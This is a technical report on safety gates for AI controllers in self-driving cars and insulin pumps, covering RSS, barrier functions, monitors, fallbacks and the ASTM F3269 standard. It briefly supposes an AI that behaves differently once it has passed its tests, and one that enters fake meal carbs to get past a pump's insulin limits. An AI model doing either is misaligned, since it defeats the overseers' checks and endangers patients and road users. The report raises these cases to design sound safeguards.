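Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can avoid every collision. A car surrounded by other cars can't escape if they swerve into it, and the only way to avoid ever being surrounded is to stay parked. RSS guarantees that the car won't cause a collision as long as other road users keep to the stated assumptions. If everyone followed RSS, there would be no collisions.

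This guarantee is weaker than the one for the tank, where the width of the drain physically limited the outflow. The figure of 8 m/s² is a convention, and the guarantee depends on the leader braking no harder than that, even if the leader's brakes could.

Safe distances that allowed for anything another car could physically do would make ordinary roads unusable. On a country road, an oncoming car that steers sideways at 3 m/s² crosses two metres of road in about 1.2 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, they close 58 metres in that time. Cars routinely pass within a few metres of each other, while airliners can keep much further apart.

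The difference between causing a collision and being in one is clearest with pedestrians. If a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement at a red light, RSS lets an approaching car keep its normal speed on the assumption that they will stay there. At 50 km/h, a car that responds in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² travels about 26 metres before it stops. It will hit a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, and under RSS it isn't responsible. A gate that permits the car to drive this way doesn't guarantee the pedestrian's safety, though the rule may be a fair one for a court to apply.

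### Ice, hidden children and faulty sensors

The formula depends on how well the tyres grip. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that its parameters can differ for wet, icy or snowy roads, but the car then has to determine which values apply. On a uniformly slippery road, the required gap stays fairly small because the leader can't stop quickly either. If neither car can speed up or brake at more than 2 m/s², the gap needed at 30 metres per second is 62 metres. But if the leader has already crossed a patch of ice and brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road, while the follower manages only 2 on the ice, the follower needs nearly 250 metres.

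The measured state doesn't include a child hidden behind a parked car. The most cautious rule would assume that every hidden spot contains someone about to move out at the worst possible speed. A car that responds in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² has to pass at no more than 14 km/h to stop within 5 metres, and a child could step out closer than that. RSS requires care near blocked views but doesn't assume this worst case, so it needs assumptions about people the car can't see as well as those it can.

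The gate can allow for errors in sensor measurements by widening the gap. If the leader's true speed could be 2 metres per second lower than the reading, for example, the gap at 30 metres per second needs about 7 metres more. A wider gap doesn't help if the sensors miss the leader altogether, so RSS calls for at least two independent systems to detect every object. If each system fails in about one hour in 30,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail together in roughly one hour in a billion. Engineers could then test each system on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But the failures might not be independent, because heavy rain could affect both systems at once, much as lightning in England disconnected a wind farm and many small generators.

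Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. With gaps of 111 metres and cars 5 metres long, a lane at 30 metres per second carries about 930 cars an hour, compared with about 1,660 at the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep. Human drivers would also keep moving into the 111-metre gaps, forcing the car behind to brake each time. Reducing the response time to 0.3 seconds, as in the table, raises the flow to about 1,440 cars an hour. Hasuo also points to work that lets cars swerve as well as brake, which shortens the required gap. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to braking systems for human drivers and maintains that the rules allow agile driving, though its guarantee still holds only when everyone complies.

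### Writing the assumptions into a standard

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers that define reasonable assumptions, because a manufacturer that chose them alone could trade safety for speed. The engineering body IEEE took a step towards this in April 2022 with its standard IEEE 2846. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the assumptions about other road users that any safety model must at least consider.

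The standard limits these to "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a person who might jump sideways into the road at any moment. Under the standard, a car plans for what experience suggests people are likely to do, instead of planning for such a jump at all times.

A later document from IEEE (2024) explains how developers can choose values for the assumptions, update them as a scene changes and check them. This makes the assumptions easier for outsiders to examine and dispute, but drivers can still violate them. Drunk drivers are foreseeable, and a car that always allowed for them would have to keep well away from every other vehicle. The standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that compliance doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

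### A gate on a learned driver

Hasuo explains how RSS can provide run-time assurance for a learned driver. When an RSS condition is about to fail, a simpler controller takes over and brakes, then hands control back once the distance is safe. But engineers have to write and prove a separate rule for each kind of traffic scenario, and there are a huge number of scenarios. The safety guarantee doesn't cover those without a rule.

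Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested a gate of this general kind in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*. Its main rule uses the RSS braking distance, and four others cover speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering in fast turns. Each rule limits throttle, brake or steering, and the gate enforces these limits as a safety filter, changing the learned driver's command as little as possible.

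The team attached the guard to an existing neural network, TFv6, without retraining it. The tests consisted of three runs on each of 100 short simulated routes with unfamiliar-looking hazards.

| Share of runs | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Collision with the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
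| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

For vehicles, collisions fell from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. The other reductions are more convincing, but with the guard the car was too slow more often, and more runs exceeded their time limit. On familiar routes, where the network already drove well, the guard slightly lowered the success rate, from 93.3% to 92.3%.

If every RSS condition had held, the car would have caused no collisions. The guard works only if the perception system detects the hazard, and much of the guard's information, including the detected objects and the planned path, comes from the network it supervises. If that network misreads the scene, the guard could receive false information. Radar provides a partial check. In one case, the network mistook a painted wall for open road, but the radar detected a solid object.

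The fallback is also incomplete. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car there because it couldn't plan another route. Stopping keeps the car from driving into anything, but it may leave the passengers in the path of oncoming traffic. A certified gate would need a fallback that ends somewhere safe, such as a lay-by.

### How driverless services argue that they are safe

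Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities, bases its safety case on tests and crash rates. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company uses to approve new software.

One criterion compares predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark. Another tests the software in conflicts that other road users start, and compares it with a reference model, such as one of an unimpaired driver watching the hazard. Engineers also check the software against written requirements and road rules. The company sets targets for unnecessary stops and stranded cars too, which is sensible because a cautious gate might stop often. Favarò and colleagues write that no single method is enough, and that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one figure. They do not publish the pass marks.

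The results on the road are very good. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies that its cars were still in about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles, including crashes that were other people's fault. These are Waymo's own figures. But in a statement to the US Senate, it also cited an analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re that estimated 92% fewer bodily injury claims over Waymo's first 25 million miles.

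Crash statistics cover things that the RSS proof leaves out, including icy roads, sensor failures and drunk drivers, so they are better evidence of whether today's taxis are safer than human drivers. But they are less informative about very rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested aiming for one fatality per billion hours of driving, and estimated that a statistical test of this would take some 30 billion miles, about 110 times what Waymo had driven. They also argued that any change to the software would require a new test, and that a simulator which predicts one version's crashes correctly may be wrong about the next. Requiring a new test after every change is probably too strict, since most updates leave much of the system alone. The concern is much more serious if an AI might deliberately drive differently after passing its tests, because its earlier crash record might then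 be worthless. A gate could still limit what the AI does.

Regulators don't demand a proof either. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the UN and EU rules for automated vehicles define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains that manufacturers must provide a structured safety argument to get approval under international regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the US government was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

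The University of York's SAFER-ADS project aims to connect newer AI with these standards. The university's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) announced a £460,000 grant from the Safeguarded AI programme to study how frontier models could drive safely in simulation and to write a safety case compatible with current automotive rules.

### Roads with one owner

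The RSS proof would be much stronger on a site where one company controls every vehicle, such as a fenced-off container port. The owner could limit every vehicle's brakes to 8 m/s², so the proof could use a measured limit instead of an assumption about other drivers. The site could also keep pedestrians out, test the surface for grip and have each vehicle report its position by radio as a check on the others' sensors. A gate would still need a larger gap for obstacles that could stop a vehicle instantly, such as a fallen container. At 10 metres per second, with the same response time, acceleration and braking as before, a gap of about 33 metres is enough even for an instant stop, and a port can leave that much space more easily than a motorway can.

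## Insulin pumps: a dose that cannot be taken back

Unlike a car, which can brake when it gets too close to the one in front, an insulin pump can't undo a dose. If it gives too much, it can only stop giving more, and the excess keeps lowering the person's blood glucose for hours. A gate on a pump therefore has to check, before each dose, how much of the insulin already given has yet to act.

People with type 1 diabetes no longer make insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose from the blood. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose every few minutes, and a pump delivers it under the skin. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), which describes one such system, states that the insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully. Too much insulin can kill a person within hours, and too little can do so within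 days.

Doctors want glucose to be between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) at least 70% of the time, and below 70 less than 4% of the time. Those are targets for an average day, whereas a gate would have to keep glucose from ever falling below 70.

### Counting the insulin that has yet to act

This simplified example is not dosing advice. Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, the floor is 70, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 40. Glucose can then fall by at most 110 without going below the floor, so at most 110/40 = 2.75 units may be active. If 2 units from earlier doses are still active, the gate can allow only 0.75 more.

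With G for glucose, A for active insulin and s for the fall per unit, the barrier function is

h = G − sA − 70.

When half a unit acts, G and sA both fall by 20, so h stays the same. Only a new dose reduces h. If the gate blocks every dose that would make h negative, glucose never falls below 70, provided s is right and nothing except insulin lowers glucose. The trading gate counts open orders for the same reason.

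A gate that looked only a short way ahead would miss the danger. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, model insulin as passing from under the skin into the blood and then out of it, both at a rate K. The share of a dose still active after t minutes is then

(1 + Kt) × e^(−Kt).

With K at 1/50 per minute, which is typical of the simulated adults, 66% of a dose is still active after one hour and 31% after two. If an AI gave 4 units at 180 mg/dL, glucose would be about 126 an hour later, which looks fine, but the remaining insulin would take it to 20. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gate for a learned controller that predicts glucose over a fixed period and blocks doses that lead to a low. That period has to cover the full time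 the insulin is active.

Both s and K vary. If the person is 30% more sensitive to insulin that day, each unit lowers glucose by 52, and the permitted 2.75 units take it from 180 to 37, which is dangerously low. To allow for this, the gate would have to cap active insulin at 2.1 units. If K can be 30% higher or lower, 18% to 50% of a dose may still be active after two hours, and the gate has to use the 50% figure.

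Meals are harder to handle because a meal might need 5 active units of insulin, and at 110 mg/dL the original rule allows only 1. If the gate waited for the food to raise glucose, the insulin would act too late to prevent high glucose. ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, advises users of most pumps to take the dose 10 to 15 minutes before eating. Those 5 units are safe only if the person then eats, so the guarantee depends on the person eating as planned.

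### Virtual patients

The simplest widely used model of the body, Bergman's minimal model, has three equations:

dG/dt = −S·G − X(G + G_b) + D

dX/dt = −P₂X + P₃I

dI/dt = −n(I + I_b) + u/V.

Here G is glucose measured from the person's resting level G_b, X is the effect of insulin on the tissues, and I is insulin in the blood measured from its resting level I_b. Food adds glucose at a rate D, the pump delivers insulin at a rate u, and V is the volume the insulin spreads through. The other letters are constants that differ between people.

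The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, is much more detailed. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and its models of sensor errors and pumps. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it in place of animal trials. The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months.

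The FDA's acceptance let researchers begin testing on people, but it didn't mean that a controller that worked in the simulator was safe. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, stresses that good simulated results don't guarantee good results in people. It also stresses that the simulator is for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs.

The simulator's history supports that caution. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the 2008 version underestimated low glucose, and its developers revised it in 2013. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that until the 2017 version, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner, although real people's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*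 reports that the simulator doesn't model physical activity. A proof based on the 2008 version would therefore have applied to virtual patients who had too few episodes of low glucose and never exercised.

### A proof for all time, on three equations

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove that their controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for all time in Bergman's model. The controller doesn't need to know the person's exact constants or when meals will come. The proof assumes that the constants lie within known ranges, that food adds glucose no faster than a set rate, and that errors in estimating the body's state are bounded.

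Because the pump can't withdraw insulin, the proof relies on the body to raise glucose from the lower limit. With the paper's average constants and a resting level of 80 mg/dL, glucose at 70 mg/dL rises on its own by only 0.28 mg/dL a minute. Any leftover insulin must lower glucose more slowly than that.

The team ran 300 three-day simulations of this model, varying the meals, the constants (by up to 30%), or both. Glucose stayed within the limits in all of them. They then tried the controller on six virtual patients in a more realistic simulator, which tracks 13 quantities instead of three. With three unannounced meals, glucose never fell below 70 and was in range 93.4% of the time on average. But it went above 180 in all six patients, so the upper limit proved for the simple model did not hold in the detailed one.

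Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover the detailed simulator. The theorem also leaves out the sensor delay and the delay while insulin is absorbed from under the skin, which is the main reason a pump is hard to control.

The bound on estimation error is doubtful too. They set it at three standard deviations and treat it as a hard limit. But with a reading every five minutes, normally distributed errors would exceed it about three times every four days.

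Other researchers have settled for a weaker guarantee. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) used a nine-quantity model and estimated the probability that glucose would stay safe for 24 hours.

### A gate around a neural network

GlucOS limits the insulin that a neural network can give when it predicts glucose and doses in advance. A much simpler controller calculates its own dose from only sensor readings and past doses. The network can give at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply a person needs even without eating, beyond what the simple controller would give. If the network is wrong, the glucose that the body releases over the next three hours should use up the excess.

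To test this, Venugopalan and colleagues made the network give ten times the right dose to 21 virtual patients. Without the gate, the patients' glucose stayed below 70 the whole time, which would have killed real people. With the gate, it was in range 78% of the time, compared with 88% for correct dosing without a gate. That is a very good result against such an extreme attack, but it doesn't establish an invariant set, and the researchers accept that a wrong prediction could still cause low glucose.

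They also used a proof tool to verify the most important code and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were correct, but less critical parts, such as user settings, interacted with them in unexpected ways.

The proofs can't show that the body will behave as the code expects, so GlucOS also checks this during use. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than the model predicts, the system stops the insulin. If this lasts over two hours, it alerts the user and hands over control. One man has used the full system since November 2023. Over 90 days, his glucose fell this much faster than predicted 9% of the time, for up to 65 minutes at a stretch. The researchers reviewed one week with him and found that exercise had caused all five long episodes.

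His results were still excellent. In his first full week with the network, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time and never below 70. But a model that is noticeably wrong 9% of the time can't support an indefinite guarantee, even for one person.

### Limits on commercial pumps

ADCES compared five automated systems sold in the United States in July 2026. All five limit automatic insulin in some way and have a fallback for losing the sensor.

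| System | Limit on automatic insulin | If sensor data stop |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Can drop to a fixed rate on reaching its delivery limits | Fixed rate, then manual mode unless the user enters a blood reading |
| Omnipod 5 | Background rate at most four times its usual level | Fixed rate after 20 minutes |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | One automatic correction an hour | Programmed rate after 20 minutes |
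| twiist | A maximum background rate set in advance | Programmed rate within 30 minutes |
| iLet | Corrections at most every five minutes | Doses from blood readings the user enters for up to 72 hours, then no insulin |

Active insulin can build up even when the rate is capped. For someone who usually needs 1 unit an hour, a rate four times as high delivers 3 extra units in an hour, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL in the earlier example. So the algorithms also have to count active insulin. Cambridge University Hospitals explains that the t:slim's algorithm does this and then gives only 60% of the correction it calculates.

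Users can get around some of these limits. ADCES warns MiniMed users not to get more insulin by entering "fake carbs", meaning food they aren't going to eat. An AI with access to the meal menu could do the same, so a gate would have to cover that menu as well as the automatic doses.

Most of the pumps keep giving insulin at a fixed rate when the sensor fails, because going without insulin for long is dangerous too. The fixed rate is a reasonable fallback for a night, but it can't adjust if the person becomes ill or exercises.

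The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data, safe treatment when devices lose contact, and a record of commands and faults, but not a proof of safety. The controller may use only sensors and pumps that meet the agency's standards.

In trials of the t:slim's algorithm, which the FDA cleared in 2019, users' glucose was in range 70% of the time, compared with 59% with the same pump and sensor without the algorithm, according to diaTribe. Users of the algorithm were still out of range for about seven hours a day. *The Impact of Insulin Pump Therapy on Glycemic Regulation*, a small study of children and adolescents, reports 2.5% of time below 70 mg/dL after six months, or 36 minutes a day, and no severe lows.

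*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a randomised trial of two older MiniMed systems. Among people whose average glucose was already fairly well controlled, those on automation spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 than those on injections. The rate of severe lows with automation was 1.82 per 100 patient-years, or one in 55 years of use. Since 129 people over six months add up to at most about 65 years, that rate probably comes from a single event, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

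Isaacs (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that automated insulin systems still rely on users to announce meals and exercise. Meal announcements may become unnecessary, since Bellini (2026), in the same publication, describes a trial in 24 adults which suggests that a new MiniMed algorithm can meet glucose targets without them.

### How much a gate could certify

If the gate had to keep glucose from falling below 70 mg/dL on every ordinary day, it could allow little insulin. *Coming of age*, a review of automated insulin delivery, reports that one person's insulin needs can range from a third to three times the planned amount, even without illness. If changes in insulin sensitivity explained that whole range, a unit could lower glucose by as much as 120 mg/dL in the earlier example, and the gate could allow only 0.92 active units at a glucose of 180. On a day when the person needed three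 times the usual insulin, those 0.92 units would lower glucose by about 12 mg/dL. The gate would allow more insulin only as they wore off.

Young children's daily insulin needs vary even more. *Islet cells in human type 1 diabetes* reports a standard deviation of up to 46% of the average, compared with about 36% in teenagers and young adults.

Adjusting the limit as conditions change helps. Villa-Tamayo and colleagues allowed for 30% uncertainty in K and used recent glucose readings to choose how much active insulin to permit. In ten simulated adults, glucose was in range 92.7% of the time with this safety layer, up from 83.8% without it, and time spent low fell from 2.1% to zero. But recent readings don't show whether someone is about to go for a run.

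Exercise lowers glucose without extra insulin, so a pump that has already stopped delivering insulin can't counteract it. If the disturbance bound includes long enough exercise, no invariant set exists for an insulin-only pump, as with the tank that leaked faster than its pump could fill it. The person has to eat sugar. *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop* describes a system that prompts the user to eat it, but someone who is asleep may not respond.

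A gate can certify a limit on how much insulin the pump gives, for example no more than 6 units in any six hours unless the user approves more. This guarantee depends on the pump's own records and hardware, not on a model of the body. A low enough cap could make an AI's worst mistake treatable with sugar instead of fatal, though it wouldn't keep glucose above 70 mg/dL.

A two-hormone pump can also give glucagon, which raises glucose, so the gate can act when glucose is too low. If a dose of glucagon reliably raised glucose by 50 mg/dL, the limit in the first example would rise from 2.75 active units to 4. But glucagon works mainly by releasing sugar stored in the liver, so it does less when those stores are low. A blocked tube or an empty reservoir would also leave 4 units active with nothing to oppose them. It would be safer to keep the limit at the insulin-only level and save the glucagon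 for exercise and mistakes.

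## How the domains compare

A gate on an insulin pump can limit how much insulin a person gets but can't keep their glucose above a floor. The other six domains have a similar split, so each domain has two rows in the table. The columns are the seven tests from the first section. "Yes" means a careful operator could pass the test, even if many operators don't.

| Domain | State measured? | Model error bounded? | Disturbances bounded? | Limits agreed? | Fallback? | Gate covers everything? | Model kept current? |
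|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: fixed boundaries | Yes | Not yet | Wind, with a margin | Yes | Turn, while fuel lasts | If it includes the throttle | Proof slow to redo |
| Aircraft: traffic nearby | Partly | Not yet | Only at long range | Yes | Climb or descend | Not the other pilot | Proof slow to redo |
| Grid: frequency | Yes | Yes | One large loss at a time | Yes | Load shedding, usually | Yes, for dispatch | With each dispatch |
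| Grid: voltage | Partly | No | No | Too loose in Spain | Can make things worse | Not neighbouring grids | Records often wrong |
| Chemical plant: established recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes, from records | Yes | Needs backup cooling | Not manual valves | Yes, with testing |
| Chemical plant: new recipe | Yes | Not before testing | Not before testing | Not before testing | Pressure relief | Not manual valves | New tests each time |
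| Laboratory: equipment | With cameras | Mostly | Unless people step in | Yes | Stop | If nothing bypasses drivers | Hours per change |
| Laboratory: new reactions | Partly | No | No | Energy cap only | Stop feed, keep cooling | If nothing bypasses drivers | Each one is new |
| Trading: orders and holdings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Send nothing | One firm only | Check every server |
| Trading: losses | Yes | No | No | Yes | Selling lowers prices | One firm only | Markets change |
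| Roads: site with one owner | Yes | Yes, by testing | Mostly | Yes | Stop | Yes | Yes, by testing |
| Roads: public | Can miss objects | If grip is known | By convention | Only for causing crashes | Braking, sometimes unsafe | Not other drivers | Grip keeps changing |
| Insulin: amount given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Per person | Stop, but not for long | If it covers meal entries | With pump checks |
| Insulin: blood glucose | With a delay | No | No | Yes | Person must eat | If it covers meal entries | Body changes daily |

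A single "no" in a row can rule out a guarantee, even if the other entries are all favorable. Traders can see prices and state their loss limits to the dollar, but without a bound on price moves, they can't prove that losses will stay within those limits.

### What the stronger rows have in common

In most of the stronger rows, one organisation owns or counts everything that matters. Grid frequency is the exception, because machines belonging to thousands of companies affect it. It still does well because it is a single number, whereas voltage differs at every substation. Having few quantities makes a safe set easier to compute and a missing quantity easier to notice.

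The fallback column depends largely on what happens when the gate does nothing. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a critical tutorial on barrier functions in robotics, calls a system passively safe if it stays within its limits without any control input. A trading account that sends no orders is passively safe with respect to its position cap, and so is a laboratory door that nobody moves. A system with momentum can exceed its limits unless something stops it in time. A vehicle approaching a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate u, needs a distance of at least v²/(2u) to stop. Insulin under the skin and unreacted ingredients in a tank pose a similar problem, because they keep acting after the gate has stopped everything it controls.

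Kim complains that some researchers state a theorem for machines with momentum, then test it on a model without momentum, where a simple rule against touching obstacles would have been enough. A good result on a robot arm that can stop instantly is therefore little evidence that the same method would work for a car.

Even something at rest isn't passively safe when there are other decision-makers around. A parked car won't hit a wall, but it can still be hit by another car. In Kim's notation, the rate of change of the margin gains a term for the obstacle's motion, which the controller can't influence. Safety then depends on an assumption about how fast the obstacle can move, and on whether the controls are strong enough to get out of its way.

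The domains also differ in how far ahead the gate must predict. In the examples from earlier sections, the car's braking takes about nine seconds and the jet's backup turn about 37 seconds, while a dose of insulin can act for six hours. The model has to be right for that whole period, which is harder over six hours, when a person can eat, exercise and fall asleep, than over nine seconds, when a driver can't do much that the rules of the road don't cover.

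When conditions change, a domain becomes weaker in both the model error and disturbances columns. For example, a plant that changes its recipe keeps its sensors, valves and written limits, but the evidence linking them to the mixture's behavior no longer applies.

### Three kinds of failure

A gate can fail because its proof is invalid or because its software doesn't do what was proved. It can also fail because the model is wrong, including its sensor readings and disturbance bounds. Even when the proof and the model are both right, the safe limits can leave out whatever caused the harm. None of the industrial accidents in the earlier sections involved a gate with a proof, so we classify them by which part of such a gate would have failed to prevent them.

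Wrong proofs are the rarest kind of failure, and no accident in this report came from a false theorem. The closest cases are programs that differed from what someone had proved or intended: the nine bugs in the GlucOS insulin software, the advice in the ACAS X aircraft system that conflicted with its theorem, and the old code on Knight Capital's eighth trading server.

Kim finds a subtler version of the problem in research papers. A designer picks a plausible barrier function, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and cites the standard theorem without checking its main condition, that every state in the set has an allowed action that satisfies the barrier test. Kim calls such a function a candidate, because until someone checks that condition, the guarantee means only that the system is safe if a safe controller exists. When the condition fails, the filter can't find a permitted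 command. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests for linear systems that detect in advance when safety limits and actuator limits conflict in this way. Outsiders can't always repeat such checks. Of the 182 papers that Schoellig and colleagues counted in a decade of conference sessions on learning-based control, 38 came with open code.

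In most of the cases, the model failed. A model of T2's reactor would have left out a reaction, and the level reading at the Texas City refinery was wrong. The British grid lost more generation in 2019 than its operator had prepared for, and the inverter models American planners used didn't match the actual inverters. The F-16's g-force overshoot and the unexpected exercise in the GlucOS case are milder examples.

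*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes the most worrying form of failure, in which a machine acts confidently on a false picture of the world while all its software keeps running normally. The paper, whose author runs a company called STATE16, points out that a barrier function doesn't check whether the state it receives is true.

When a model and a simulator disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car following certain rules never hits the one in front, however long the trip. They then found that the simulator's "brake" command, which lowered the car's target speed by one notch, could speed the car up. For example, a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 got a new target of 15 and accelerated towards it. The proof applied to the written specification,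 which the simulator didn't follow. In some other runs, the car crashed even though it braked as the proof required. Those crashes disappeared when the simulator used shorter time steps, so the simulator's arithmetic was at fault.

The third kind is the hardest to detect, because nothing contradicts the model before the harm occurs. Examples include Citigroup's missing limit on whole baskets of orders, the pedestrians whom the RSS driving rules leave unprotected, and the laboratory hazards that LabGuard had no way to check. Better sensors or proofs would not have helped in any of these cases, because someone first had to decide that the model should cover the harm.

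The Spanish blackout belongs to both of the last two kinds, because the operator's calculations relied on voltage control that it didn't get and its voltage limits were too loose.

### Checking whether the model still holds

Probabilities are harder to monitor than hard bounds. One value above a bound, such as the one on the tank's drainage, disproves it, but no single outcome disproves a probability. Repeating an ordinary statistical test doesn't solve this because false alarms accumulate. An operator who tests the model every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 99.4% chance of at least one in 100 independent tests.

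*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a monitor that works like a gambler betting against the model. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes everything at each step, on terms that can't make money on average if the model is right. The monitor raises the alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

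In their example, a robot moves along a line, and its model puts the chance that a move to the right succeeds between 65% and 85%. One permitted bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Even at 85%, the average multiplier is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the gambler can't profit. Suppose that a wind missing from the model raises the success rate to 95%. The wealth then grows by about 4.6% per move and reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right. The best possible bet would take about 59. But if the true rate is 88%, only just outside the model's range, even the best bet needs about 800 moves. Large errors show up quickly and small ones slowly, so the gate's own margin has to cover the small ones in the meantime.

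The monitors' false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 23 simulated environments. The new design missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor with access to the truth raised an alarm, while two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. In simulated windy grids, a version that used the robot's position detected nearly twice as many mismatches as one that didn't, so engineers need some idea of how their model might fail before they can choose what to monitor. The theory covers systems with a finite number of states, so to apply it to a reactor, engineers would first have to divide the reactor's temperature into ranges.

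A monitor can't test a model under conditions the system hasn't yet encountered. Years of small losses on a grid can fit the model perfectly without providing any evidence about the largest loss, just as T2's cooler batches couldn't reveal the solvent reaction.

A monitor can also be too strict. Prebet and colleagues planned to use a shield, which blocks unsafe commands, only while the simulated traffic moved as their model predicted. But the traffic differed from the model so often that the shield would have been off in most states, so they relaxed the check to ask only whether the current state was inside the invariant set. The shielded car then had no crashes in 1,000 runs in which the car in front braked hard. Without a shield, it crashed in 99.6% of them. The relaxed shield clearly helped, but its crash-free record is a test result rather than a proven guarantee, because the simulator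 didn't strictly meet the proof's conditions.

### After an alarm

The next step depends on how inaccurate the model is. If the gate can recompute its safe set with a wider bound, and the system is still inside the new set, the AI can continue with less freedom. Otherwise the fallback has to start, or a person who is awake, trained and able to act in time has to take over.

The fallback often relies on the model that has just failed. The F-16's backup turn was designed for a plane with enough airspeed, and Spain's load shedding was designed for a grid short of power. It is therefore valuable to have a second fallback that needs no prediction, such as a disk that bursts at a set pressure or a command that cancels every open order. This fallback can be crude, since it is needed only after the better safeguards have failed.

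### Recertifying after a change

An operator has to re-examine the proof when the equipment, the gate or the surroundings change, but not when the AI does. The highway study shows how much work this saves. Checking one neural network directly took 3.6 hours, and checking another, with only two layers of 16 neurons, took 1.9 hours. Prebet and colleagues warn that the time grows exponentially with the network's size, and a new network needs a new check. A computer checked each of the main proofs about the driving rules in about 15 seconds, and those proofs apply to any network behind the gate. They also treat braking strength as a variable, so they still hold for a car with weaker brakes once its braking strength is entered in the formula.

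Writing the original proof takes far longer than checking it. Somebody also has to notice that a change matters, and nobody noticed in several cases, including T2's larger batches and Citigroup's outdated price threshold.

One remedy would be to list every software version, setting and part that the proof assumes, and have the gate compare that list with the equipment each time it starts. If they differed, the AI would get less authority until an engineer had looked at the difference. A check like this would probably have caught Knight's eighth server before the market opened.

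### The aviation standard

Aviation already has a published standard for gates of this kind. ASTM International, a standards organisation, first approved F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function" not developed to normal aerospace standards, including machine learning. In its example of a ground-collision system, the complex function is the human pilot.

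Four trusted components surround the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor watches for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides the fallback, and a switch selects which commands reach the aircraft. The monitor has to act at a threshold inside the outer bounds. The designer sets this threshold by adding up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Crossing an outer bound counts as a failure of the whole system. If 4 g had been the outer bound in the F-16 tests, the small overshoots would have counted as failures.

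The standard also defines where the protection applies:

coverage = (states where some recovery function works) ∩ (states where some monitor works).

Designers must show both parts in advance and use the system only within the overlap. The F-16's backup turn, for example, would not cover inverted flight. This requirement forces designers to state where their protection ends, which many of the research papers do less clearly.

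The ASTM standard lets designers show compliance by ordinary engineering methods, without proving that the safe states form an invariant set, so two approved systems could rest on very different evidence. It does require the input manager to check all data for consistency, partly by comparing independent measurements with known models of behaviour. These checks could catch a false reading like the one at Texas City, and might also reveal that a model has gone out of date.

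One benefit, according to ASTM, is that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This may be the most useful benefit for AI, since developers replace models every few months. In the standard, ASTM also warns designers not to use a gate to make up for a badly designed controller.

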